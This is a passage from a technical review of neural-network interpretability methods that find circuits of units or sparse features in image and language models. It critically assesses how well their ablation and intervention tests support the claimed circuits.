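where $a_m$ is the activation of the earlier unit and $\lVert a_n\rVert$ the overall size of the later unit's activation map. The score is high when the earlier unit is active and a small increase in it would raise the later one. The method keeps a fixed number of units per layer, choosing those with the highest total scores to the units it has kept in neighbouring layers, and sweeps back and forth until the selection stops changing. With five units per layer and 100 pictures of cars, it recovered every unit of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found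 by hand in InceptionV1, plus some further car units.

### Granular Concept Circuits

Both earlier methods produce one circuit for each class or set of example images. Kwon and colleagues designed Granular Concept Circuits to find a separate circuit for each concept in a single image. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method returned 17 circuits, including one each for the sky, flags and a clock.

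The search begins with every unit whose activation on the image is in the top 1% of that unit's activations across all images. In a collection of 50,000 images, the image would have to be among the unit's top 500.

To find links from a unit $s$, the method mutes it (sets it to zero) and records how far each unit $t$ in the next layer falls. It then divides each fall by the total:

$$D_{st}=\max\big(0,\;a_t-a_t^{\,s\leftarrow 0}\big),\qquad S_{NS}(s,t)=\frac{D_{st}}{\sum_j D_{sj}}$$

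Suppose muting $s$ lowers three units by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and raises a fourth by 0.5. Their sensitivity scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The scores would be the same if the three decreases were a hundred times smaller. The score therefore ranks a unit's targets but doesn't measure how strongly the unit affects them.

The second score is the overlap between the two units' top-activating images, a measure of relatedness discussed earlier. The method links two units only if both scores reach cut-offs set from the data. For sensitivity, it uses peaks over threshold, which takes the scores above a high percentile, fits a curve to how far they exceed it, and derives the cut-off from that curve. Kwon and colleagues recommend starting from the 90th to 95th percentile. For overlap, the cut-off is the average over all units in the next layer.

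The average is a lenient threshold when most pairs share no images. If each unit's set holds 50 images and the average overlap is 0.01, a single shared image gives an overlap of 0.02, which passes. At least one unit in each layer will also pass, even if the whole layer is unrelated to $s$, because scores can't all be below their average.

With the thresholds in place, the search loop is short:

1. Mute a starting unit while the network processes the image.
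2. Compute both scores for every unit in the next layer and link the starting unit to those that pass both thresholds.
3. Repeat from each newly linked unit until no further unit passes.
4. Do the same for the other starting units, each of which yields its own circuit.

In a ResNet, this procedure easily picks up copies of the same signal. A shortcut adds each channel of one block to the same channel of the next, so muting a channel usually lowers the channel with the same number in the next block, even if the block between them does nothing with the signal. The two channels will probably share many top images as well. Kwon and colleagues list the channel numbers of several ResNet-50 circuits. One contains channel 861 in four consecutive blocks, and two others contain channels 618 and 1617 in three blocks each. These links are real dependences, but at least part of each comes from the shortcut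 carrying the signal forward rather than from new computation.

### Removing the circuits and showing them to people

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues ablated the circuit units for each of 100 random ImageNet pictures and measured the logit, the network's raw score for a class before it converts scores into probabilities. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random units, and the same number of units from outside the circuits.

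| Network | Intact | Without circuit units | Without random units | Without units outside the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

In ResNet-50, removing the circuits caused a drop of 10.76 points, about seven times the 1.51-point drop from removing random units. In MobileNetV3, the ratio was less than two. Similarly, average accuracy across three image transformers fell from 73.6% to 39.7% without the circuit units but only to 72.8% without random ones. The damage hardly changed as the starting percentile for the sensitivity threshold varied from the 60th to the 95th. Kwon and colleagues suggest that an image engages only a small part of the network and that looser thresholds mostly add redundant units.

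They also tested the links in the last block of ResNet-50. Removing links in order from strongest to weakest steadily lowered performance, and adding them back in the same order restored it. Removing enough links in any order would eventually lower performance, so a comparison with another method is more informative. Rajaram and colleagues did not filter their links by overlap, and those links gave slightly steeper curves. At least on this test, requiring shared images did not help find the links that matter most to the output.

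In a study with 33 people, the circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for covering its different concepts and 4.45 for capturing what several images had in common. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome. These ratings are weak evidence about how the network computes. Participants judged units by their top images, and the method had linked those units partly because their top images overlapped, so some visual coherence was almost guaranteed.

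The circuits can still help diagnose mistakes. When ResNet-50 misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball, muting units in a circuit whose images resembled soccer balls raised the score for the correct class. Doubling the activations in a circuit for black, dog-like objects also raised it.

### NeurFlow

A Granular Concept Circuit is built forwards from units that respond to one image, whereas *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from a class. It cuts images that the network assigns to the class into about 2,500 patches of three sizes, so that small patches can reveal responses to simple patterns and large ones can reveal responses to whole objects. The concept of a unit $a$ is the set $V_a$ of the 50 patches that activate it most.

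They then look for the few units in the previous layer that determine what $a$ responds to. If removing a set $S$ of earlier units changes the top 50 patches to $V_a^{S}$, the ideal choice is

$$S_a=\arg\min_{|S|\le\tau}\big|V_a^{S}\cap V_a\big|$$

that is, the set of at most $\tau$ units whose removal leaves the fewest of the original patches in place. Cao and colleagues call these the *core concept neurons* of $a$ and usually set $\tau$ to 16. This is a more direct definition of dependence than a drop in activation, since a unit could become weaker on every patch and still prefer the same ones. An exact search is hopeless, however. A layer of 2,048 units has more than $10^{39}$ subsets of size 16.

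NeurFlow therefore scores each earlier unit $s$ separately with *integrated gradients*, a method that averages the derivative along a path from zero to the actual activation:

$$T(a,s)=\sum_{v\in V_a}\sum_{p}x_p\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\frac nN x}$$

Here $x_p$ is the activation of $s$ at position $p$ for patch $v$, and $N$ is 50. The 16 units with the largest absolute scores become the core units, so inhibiting units can qualify.

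The toy car network from earlier, $2\times\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{wheel}+\text{window}-1.5)$, illustrates the effect of the averaging. In its usual form, integrated gradients raises all inputs from zero together. If wheel and window both end at 1, the derivative with respect to each is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 2 for the last quarter, so each input scores 0.5. The scores add up to the car feature's full activation of 1. Ablating either input alone lowers the activation by 1, while the plain derivative gives an estimate of 2 for each input.

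The method starts from the class output and finds its core units, then the core units of those units, and so on down the layers. To handle polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept, it splits each unit's 50 patches into clusters of patches that produce similar activations in the network. A unit that responds to both petals and wings would have two clusters, and each of its core units would get a separate link weight for each cluster. The method then groups core units in the same layer if a cluster of patches from one resembles a cluster from the other, so a polysemantic unit can join several groups. The weight between two groups in successive layers is the sum of the link weights between their members. Finally, the language model GPT-4o writes the labels.

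NeurFlow uses relatedness to group units within a layer, not to filter the links between layers. A wheel unit that strongly influences a car unit therefore stays in the circuit even though their patches differ. This avoids the main problem with requiring every link to connect related concepts.

### Tests of the core units

Cao and colleagues couldn't search every subset, so they compared the core units with random sets. In each layer of each network, they examined 50 target units with core sets of 10, 30 and 50 earlier units, and compared each core set with 100 random sets of the same size, making 15,000 comparisons per layer. In every case, removing the core units left fewer of the original patches on average than removing random units. Individual random sets rarely left fewer than the core units, and then only by a negligible margin.

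Choosing the 16 earlier units with the largest weights to the target, a simpler method, came closer to matching Cao and colleagues' own. Their method's average advantage was 0.082 in ResNet-50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), or about four of the 50 patches per unit in the first network and less than one in the second. Large weights alone thus identify much the same influences between directly connected layers, but they can't be used between layers further apart.

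The scores also predict the effects of single units better than those of sets. In every layer tested, a unit's score had a correlation above 0.6 with the measured change in the target's patches, but summed scores became less predictive as sets grew. This may be because the units interact, as wheel and window do in the toy network, or because large random sets resemble one another, which leaves less variation to predict.

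Cao and colleagues also tested how the core units affect the network's predictions. For 50 classes, they masked either the core units or all the others, in one layer or several. Masking the core units lowered accuracy much more than masking equally many random units. At one late layer of GoogLeNet, masking the core units reduced accuracy almost to zero, while random masking had little effect. Retaining only the core units preserved accuracy much better than retaining only random ones, although the results were unstable with only four or eight units per target.

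The selection of core units is fairly stable. When Cao and colleagues varied the number of patches per unit from 30 to 190, at least 14 of the 16 stayed the same on average. *Certified Circuits* (2026) provides guarantees that a limited change to the example images won't alter which units belong to a circuit.

### The "bee" case

In 2024, Younghyun Kim and colleagues used keywords from automatically written captions to suggest that flower petals biased ResNet-50 when it recognised bees. Captions can show only that petals and the prediction occur together. Cao and colleagues looked for the cause in NeurFlow's circuit for "bee". The circuit has three groups in the last block, for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees.

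A picture's score for a group measures how strongly the two match. It is the geometric mean of the activations of the group's units, each divided by that unit's maximum. Two units at 0.9 and 0.1 of their maximum give a score of 0.3, and a single unit with zero activation makes the score zero. Most pictures that the network misclassified as bees scored high for the petal and green-background groups. Masking the units in those groups changed the probabilities drastically, and the network no longer classified the pictures as bees. Masking random units made almost no difference.

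Cao and colleagues also checked the groups' names by masking each group and finding the pictures whose "bee" score fell most. For the petal group, these pictures showed petals, which is good evidence that units that respond to petals push the network towards "bee". The check also uncovered the green-background bias, which the captions had not revealed. But a debugging tool only needs to find units with an unwanted effect, so the result would be equally useful if each petal unit acted on its own.

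### Sparse features in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds circuits from SAE features instead of units. The procedure averages each feature's activation over all patches of an image and picks the last-layer features that matter most to the class. It then works backwards, adding the features with the strongest estimated effects through those already picked. The procedure doesn't require the concepts to be related. People interpret the features separately, and the researchers annotated about 6,600 by hand across three models.

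In the circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate the early layers, features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and persists to the end. The circuit for "freight car" combines features for wheels, containers and graffiti. The graffiti feature reflects a bias in the training photographs. For each of seven classes with such biases, the researchers used the circuit to help find one unwanted feature, then ablated that feature alone. The network got better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures showing only the misleading cue (AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), and its accuracy barely changed.

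Feature circuits also reproduced the output much better than circuits of single units. Their faithfulness scores were 94 out of 100 in an ordinary vision transformer and 82 in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, while circuits of single units scored 61 and 32. The single units here appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of the MLP, and Arora and colleagues found that this kind of choice can make single units look much worse than they are. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the recent successes of single units in language models.

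Work in 2026 has begun to apply other sparse features to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces each MLP in a model that handles both images and text with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce the MLP's outputs from its inputs, and traces influences between the transcoders' features. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) considers a related design for vision transformers.

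### Active units or meaningful groups?

Nearly all of these ablation tests share a weakness. They compare the chosen units, which are active on the images in question, with random units, many of which are not. Granular Concept Circuits start from units whose activations are in their top 1%. The units added later must be active too, at least in a ResNet, because a ReLU output that is already zero can't fall. NeurFlow's score multiplies each activation by a derivative, so an inactive unit always scores zero. Removing active units changes more of what the network is processing than removing random ones, whether or not the active units form groups.

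A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 100 of a layer's 1,000 units are active on an image, and that each active unit adds 0.1 to the class score without interacting with the others. A method that picks 20 active units lowers the score by 2 when it removes them. Twenty random units include only two active ones on average, so removing them lowers the score by 0.2. Removing the "circuit" therefore lowers the score ten times as much as removing the random set, although any 20 active units would have had the same effect. That ratio is bigger than Kwon and colleagues found in any of their four convolutional networks.

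The remedy is to draw the random units from the same layers and match them for activity on the same image. In the example, the matched set would also lower the score by 2, so the apparent advantage would disappear.

To show that the grouping matters, the comparison units have to be similar in individual influence as well as activity. Suppose now that 20 of the active units add 0.3 each and the other 80 add 0.05 each, so the score is still 10. If a method finds the 20 influential units, removing them lowers the score by 6, while removing an equally active random set of 20 lowers it by 2 on average. This difference comes entirely from the units' individual influence, because they still don't interact.

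A researcher could get such a comparison for Granular Concept Circuits by swapping units between the circuits of one image, layer by layer. Each shuffled group would have the same number of units as before, from the same pool of active and influential units, but would mix clock units with flag and sky units. If the original grouping matters, muting an early clock unit should weaken the later units of its own circuit more than those of a shuffled one, and removing the clock circuit should harm clock recognition in particular. Removing all the circuits at once can't test this, because shuffling leaves the full set of units unchanged.

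Kwon and colleagues match their random sets to the circuits only in number of units. Their units from outside the circuits are probably an even weaker comparison than random ones, since the circuits contain many of the most active units. That would explain why removing units from outside the circuits does less damage than removing random units in all four networks.

Cao and colleagues also match their controls only for number of units. Their core units overlap heavily with those chosen by NeuronMCT, which selects units important to the output without considering groups (F1 of 0.72 in ResNet-50 and 0.79 in GoogLeNet). The masking results may therefore mostly reflect the importance of individual units.

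The vision-transformer study describes its random circuits only as random selections of features. These random circuits reproduce the output much less well than the chosen circuits, but the removal test distinguishes poorly between the two. The test measures how much of the class score disappears when a circuit is removed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaged over circuits of many sizes, random circuits score 78 to 90 and the chosen ones nearly 100.

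In 2024, Rajaram and colleagues compared their circuits with the most active units. They trained InceptionV1 further on artificial pictures, each combining two objects, such as a tabby cat and pajamas. For each object they found a circuit and cut the connections between its units in the first two of the layers studied, leaving the other units at their normal values. Cutting random units, or units with large weights, had a negligible effect. Cutting the most active units in each layer lowered accuracy considerably, but cutting the circuit lowered it much more, so activity explains only part of the damage.

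The damage was also specific. Without its sports-car circuit, the network split its predictions for a picture of a sports car and a loafer roughly equally among all the classes that included loafers, so it still recognized the loafer but not the sports car.

In a second test, on ordinary car pictures, Rajaram and colleagues compared their circuit with a set of units chosen for their influence on the output. They altered only the paths within each set, and their circuit again had the larger effect. This is some evidence that its advantage doesn't come only from the influence of individual units. But the method had selected the circuit's units for strong connections to one another, so the comparison favoured it. A stricter test would use the artificial pictures and cut the paths from tabby units to pajama units. Both sets are active and influential on a picture containing both objects, so if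 the connections are organised by concept, cutting these mixed paths should do much less harm than cutting the paths among the tabby units. None of these studies reports that comparison.

Another way to reduce the effect of activity is to change what replaces the original values. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the connections that a vision transformer needs to recognise a class. To test a connection, they replace its signal with the one it carries for an edited copy of the image, in which an image-editing model has replaced the object with background. Because the edited image is still realistic, the test mainly removes information about the object instead of silencing whatever was active. They apply the test to connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which have no concept labels, but the same replacement would work for groups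 of labelled units.

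## Groups of sparse features in language models

Methods for language models group the sparse features that a prompt activates, much as methods for image models group the units that respond to a picture or a class. The methods that need the least compute link features whose activity rises and falls together over the prompt. Others estimate how strongly each feature influences the other features and the predicted word, then merge features that seem to have the same function.

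### Features that fire together

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built groups in Gemma 2 2B from a handful of prompts. A typical prompt gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and then stops after "The capital city of China is". In every layer, an SAE rewrites the residual stream as 16,384 features. The grouping has four steps:

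1. Keep every feature that is among the five most active in its layer at any token.
2. Correlate each kept feature with each kept feature in the next layer, over the tokens of this one prompt, and link pairs that correlate above 0.9.
3. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because these are usually too generic to interpret.
4. Report each connected component of what remains.

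Deng and colleagues linked features without using their meanings and named the resulting components afterwards. The features' published descriptions were little help in naming them. In the components from prompts about Spain, no description mentioned Spain. Some components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, and some for translation languages were described as being about programming. A method that links features by description would have missed these groups.

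For questions about countries, Deng and colleagues instead named components by their effects. Ablating a single component usually hardly changed the model's prediction, but two or three components usually changed it a lot. Without one component, the model's top answers for the capital of China became Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so this component represents China. Without another, the top predictions included "the" and "China", so it represents the request for a capital. No single component was enough for translating words or transforming verbs, so they combined several that seemed relevant.

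### Correlation over thirty tokens

The prompt about capitals has roughly 30 tokens, which is very little data for a correlation. Suppose two features fire on the token "China" and nowhere else. Their correlation is exactly 1. If one of them also fires at one other token, just as strongly, then

$$r=\frac{\frac{1}{30}-\frac{1}{30}\cdot\frac{2}{30}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{30}\cdot\frac{29}{30}}\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{30}\cdot\frac{28}{30}}}\approx 0.69$$

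A single extra firing lowers the pair's score from perfect to well below the threshold, though the pair would still pass if that firing were less than about half as strong. So for features that fire rarely, the rule mostly tests whether they peak at the same token.

Many pairs will pass this test by accident. If two adjacent layers both have 60 features that each fire at one random token, about 120 of the 3,600 pairs will fire at the same token and correlate perfectly. Features can also fire together because they respond to different aspects of the same word. One might respond to China, another to Asia and a third to the names of large countries, and all three would join the same component even if none affected the others. Other links will join copies of a single feature that persists in the residual stream.

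Deng and colleagues remove some accidental members by keeping only the features that recur across prompts. For example, their China component contains the features shared by prompts about China's capital, currency and language. But all of these prompts contain the word "China", so features that merely respond to that word will be kept too.

### Swapping one component for another

Interventions provide much better evidence. Deng and colleagues asked the model new questions in a different format, such as what the main language in China is. They ablated the China component and raised every feature in the Nigeria component by a fraction of its maximum activation. The model answered "English", which is correct for Nigeria, and its next most likely answers were other languages spoken there. They also swapped relations, so that a question about a country's language got its capital as the answer,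 and then swapped both at once. These are the average success rates:

| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

At least some features in the Nigeria component must carry information about Nigeria that later layers can use, because amplifying the component produces the right capital, currency and language. This would be unlikely if the component contained only features that happen to peak at the same token.

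The success rates are somewhat optimistic, since Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that worked best on the same cases they report. When they swapped countries, raising features by 10% of their maximum gave the 96% success rate in the table, while 5% gave 87%, 15% gave 84% and 20% gave only 54%. Tuning therefore explains only a few percentage points of the effect.

The results for verbs are weak partly because the method could not capture some relations, and swapping in "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked. Some components also seem to have been labeled wrongly. When the researchers tried to get the past tense of "sink", the model produced "sought" in one case and "slid" in another, so the component labeled "sink" may represent words that begin with "s".

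To find out whether groups work better than single features, Deng and colleagues repeated the country swaps with only the most influential feature for each concept and relation. Success fell to 83% for countries, 83% for relations and 75% for both. A single feature is thus enough for most of the successful swaps, and using the whole group raises the success rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from making a larger change, because at a given strength, amplifying many features changes the residual stream more than amplifying one.

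They also checked whether ablating a component harms unrelated answers. With the country components ablated one pair at a time, the model still answered all other country questions correctly, did just as well on verbs, and scored 93% on translation. The verb components were much less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy to 73% on countries, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

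None of these tests shows that the links within a component matter. The intervention sets the component's features in every layer at once, so no signal has to travel from one feature to the next. A better test would amplify only the features in the earliest layer and measure whether the later ones activate.

### Attribution graphs

Other methods estimate influence directly instead of inferring it from correlation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used derivatives to find the SAE features that most affect a chosen output, and joined them into a causal graph. In 2025, a team at Anthropic introduced the attribution graph, which describes how a model processes a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on them and the most likely next tokens. Each link's weight estimates how much one node contributes to another.

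In the Anthropic version, the features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's MLPs and lets each feature write to several later layers. To make contributions add up, the method treats the model as linear around a single prompt by recording quantities such as attention patterns as the model runs and holding them constant when computing derivatives. The weight of a link from $s$ to $t$ is then $s(x)\cdot\partial t/\partial s$, the usual derivative-based estimate with a reference value of zero.

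Arora and colleagues use a version for single MLP units, which shows why holding quantities constant helps. Llama's MLPs use the function SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1. At $z=2$, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Multiplying the input by the ordinary derivative, 1.09, gives an estimated contribution of 2.18, which is too high. Holding the factor at 0.88 gives exactly 1.76. The MLPs also multiply pairs of values together. For values of 3 and 4, the usual formula assigns the whole product of 12 to each, so the method halves this to 6 each.

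An attribution graph built this way applies only to its own prompt, because the recorded quantities differ on other inputs. It also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show what information moved from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

Even after the method discards nodes with little influence, the graph is usually too big to read. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features, and they cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to interpret one. Most of that time goes into merging features that seem to play the same role into supernodes. A published graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has five supernodes made up of 21 features,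 and a person picked those features from more than a thousand.

A supernode such as "Texas" represents one step of processing, even if its features lie in several layers. It differs from the candidate groups in earlier sections, such as the clothing circuit that Massidda and Bacciu found, which contains units from successive stages. The proposed circuit is the chain of supernodes from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", so a supernode can be coherent even if the links between supernodes are wrong.

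### Three ways to automate the merging

Birardi and Paulo, who first posted their method in November 2025, compare how features behave on several related prompts. For example, one feature fires on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt. It could be detecting the word "is" or helping to predict the next word. To tell which, they have a language model write four or five more prompts about the same concepts. On these prompts, the feature also fires on "the" and "as", and it fires most strongly just before the word "capital", so it gets the label "Say (capital)".

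Fixed rules sort features into four roles, based on whether a feature responds to the same content word every time, to several related content words, to function words that precede a particular word, or diffusely to much of the prompt. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. In the Dallas graph, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. Anyone can check why the rules grouped a feature as they did, which is an advantage over the other methods.

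ADAG, from April 2026, compares features by their causes and effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, give each feature two lists of numbers for every prompt. One contains the contribution of each input token to the feature's activation, and the other contains the feature's contribution to each likely next token. They compute the cosine similarity between two features' input lists, $a$, and between their output lists, $b$, replace negative values with zero, and combine the two as

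$$s=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If two features respond to the same words ($a=0.9$) but have nearly unrelated effects ($b=0.1$), their similarity is 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. If they push the output in opposite directions, their similarity is 0. Otherwise, a feature that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it could end up in the same supernode and cancel out. ADAG averages these scores over the prompts in which both features appear, then runs a standard clustering algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters.

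Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried the simplest approach and had a language model group the features. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature using five passages that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge, rename or drop groups. Each graph costs about 5 to 60 cents to process, depending on its size. The model isn't given a feature's layer, the token it fires on or its connections to other features, so it groups features only by how related their descriptions are.

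### Coherent groups that explain little

Birardi and Paulo score their Dallas supernodes by how much of the graph they cover. About 53% of the influence from input to output flows through grouped features, compared with 30% for the human version. But the automated version has more than 20 times as many features, so we should expect it to cover more. The score also depends only on which features are grouped, so shuffling all 458 features among the eight supernodes would not change it.

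ADAG's scores depend on the grouping. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% under k-means, a common clustering method. But the clusters are not well separated. Their silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a high score means that items fit their own cluster much better than any other. Arora and colleagues also calculate this score from the same lists that formed the clusters, so it doesn't provide independent support.

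A language model can describe a given group of features as well as a person can. Arora and colleagues took eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas prompt and had both an expert and a language model describe them. A second model then predicted each group's inputs and effects from the descriptions alone. For inputs, its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.78 when it used the expert's descriptions and 0.77 when it used the language model's. For effects, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.81, although the language model's scores come from the best of 20 attempts at each description.

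Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human ones on 15 published graphs, using two tests:

| Groups | Pick the group's feature out of ten | Pick the group's five passages out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 67% | 82% |
| Made by the language model, 50 most influential features | 81% | 82% |
| Made by the language model, all features | 93% | 83% |
| Random | 22% | 55% |

The first test measures whether a feature's description fits the group. This favours the language model because, unlike people, it formed its groups from those descriptions. Its advantage almost disappears in the second test, which uses passages that activate the features. The language model's groups and people's groups are both far more coherent than random ones.

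Coherence can still be a poor guide to how the model works, as Patel and colleagues show with about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had found that language models add numbers along two parallel pathways, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the answer. Only 12 of the pipeline's 1,885 groups had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after symbols in the prompt, such as the plus sign or a particular digit, and a group like that can be coherent without revealing how the model adds. The groups still scored 87% on the first test and 70% on the second.

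The method works better on factual questions. The pipeline found a supernode for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the pipeline missed them, and in the third the graph had no such feature. GPT-5 mini is given the prompt while grouping and can link Dallas to Texas on its own, so it could report a "Texas" group that isn't there. Pairing the prompt with feature descriptions from a different one would show how often this happens.

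### Groups against equally influential features

Birardi and Paulo test their supernodes by trying to change the model's answer. For example, when a question is about a city in Indiana, they suppress the supernodes for Indiana and amplify those for Minnesota. The swap succeeds if Minnesota's capital appears in the output. They run these swaps for US states, books, products and paintings, with two kinds of control.

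The random control uses the same number of features from the same layers, but only features that belong to no supernode related to the task's concepts. The labelled features could still work better than these because they are individually more influential, regardless of their concepts, so Birardi and Paulo also use an influence-matched control. For each swap, they add up the influence of the labelled features in the attribution graph. They then select from all features, starting with the most influential and ignoring labels and supernodes, until they reach the same total. They treat the selected features the same way as the labelled ones.

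| Task | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Equally influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These figures overstate the advantage of the labels, because the labelled method could try seven combinations of supernodes for each swap and keep the best, while the influence-matched control had only one set of features. In the states task, for instance, the combinations were the city, the state, the capital, any two of them or all three. Both methods could search for a good amplification strength.

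A closer comparison limits the labelled method to a single set as well, one with all three kinds of supernode. Its success rate then drops to 43.1% for states, 15.6% for books, 25.8% for products and 11.1% for paintings. Its advantage over equally influential features remains large for states and products but is much smaller for books. For paintings there may be no advantage, since the control covered only 56 pairs. The control's total influence also no longer exactly matches that of the labelled set, because Birardi and Paulo had set it to equal that of the best combination.

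The labelled sets also contain many more features than the influence-matched ones, but a smaller experiment helps rule this out as the explanation. Birardi and Paulo always made Dallas the target and used 49 other states as sources. Their supernodes, with about 97 amplified features per attempt, produced "Austin" for 40 of the 49. The 100 most influential features carried twice as much influence but succeeded for only 6. The human-made supernodes succeeded for 38 with an average of four features, so choosing the right features matters more than using many.

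Even in this experiment, only the labelled methods allowed a choice among combinations of features; the control simply used the most influential ones. In an earlier version, Birardi and Paulo used the labels to choose combinations for the control too, and its success rate with the 100 most influential features was 69% instead of 12%. They discarded this version because the control was no longer free of labels, but it helps explain what the labels contribute. About 90% of the 21 most influential Dallas features were in the labelled supernodes, so the control had mostly relevant features but no way to leave out the ones that interfered.

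In the books task, the model has to name the author who created a character. Swapping the book and author supernodes worked in 66.7% of cases, but also swapping the character supernode reduced the success rate to 5.6%. The labels are useful here because they separate features by role. A stricter control would also make seven attempts with the influential features, using random subsets of the same sizes.

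In the random control for US states, Birardi and Paulo report a 4.6% success rate for individual random sets, but only 0.7% when they take the best of three for each swap. The best of three can't succeed less often than the average set, so the two rates must come from different scoring or an error. Both are far below 43.1%, so the conclusion for states doesn't depend on which is right.

Removing the original answer was much easier than installing a new one. In the states task, the labelled intervention removed the original answer in 93% of cases, and random features did so in 83%. In the books task, random features removed it more often (88%) than the labelled intervention did (64%). A study that measured only whether the original answer disappeared would therefore have found little advantage for the labelled groups in the states task and a disadvantage in the books task.

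Patel and colleagues found that setting the supernode for the unstated state or country to zero made the correct answer less likely, and that doubling it made the answer more likely. But they don't report a matched control for these interventions. Their graphs contain only the 40 to 80 most influential features for each prompt, so many other groups of similar influence might have had the same effect.

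Arora and colleagues compared the effects of different clusters. On the Dallas prompt, ablating most clusters hardly changed the prediction. Ablating one labelled as producing the first token of a capital changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", as its label would suggest. They then studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to recommend a dangerous dose of pills. They grouped the relevant units into 20 clusters and rescaled each cluster in turn. Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful. Five clusters had these effects:

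| Label of the cluster | Harmful answers when set to zero | When doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first cluster has only 13 units and behaves as its label implies, since the model gives more dangerous advice without it. The fourth does the opposite of what its label implies. Removing the "medication safety deflection" cluster eliminated harmful answers, and removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" cluster doubled them, although the labels imply the reverse. The clusters have strong and distinct effects, which is useful for finding out why the prompt works, but their labels are a less reliable guide to those effects.

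### Single units as the nodes of a circuit

ADAG uses the hidden units of the MLPs as its features, without any sparse autoencoder or transcoder. The justification comes from the work of Arora and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, where about 200 such units did as well as SAE features. They took the test from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It measures $m$, the amount by which the model's logit for the correct verb form exceeds that for the wrong one. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$,

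$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the result when every unit outside the circuit has its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ the result when all units do. A second score, completeness, replaces $m(C)$ with the result when only the circuit's units are averaged. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The second score matters because other units may be able to do the same job as a backup. The 200 units come close to the ideal on both scores.

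When Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important units and removed links between them, they still needed about 100,000 links to keep faithfulness above 80%. A diagram of that size is too large to read, so single units need grouping as much as sparse features do.

For the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues found 257 important units and hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six categories that the Anthropic team had found with transcoders in a different model. Rescaling the units in five of the six categories changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" units made the model answer with the capitals of other states. The agreement between the two models is encouraging but partly due to selection, since Arora and colleagues knew the earlier result and left out more than 90% of the units.

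One unit in the category "say a capital" had an especially strong effect. Rescaling it alone could change the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Rescaling only the whole category would have made the other units seem partly responsible for an effect that this one can produce by itself.

The finding makes single units a stronger baseline for methods based on sparse features. Single units are already part of the model, so they require no extra training. Arora and colleagues note that the Anthropic team compared its cross-layer transcoders with units selected by activation, but not with units selected by the same kind of influence score. They argue that anyone who proposes a new sparse method should report a comparison with units selected by influence.

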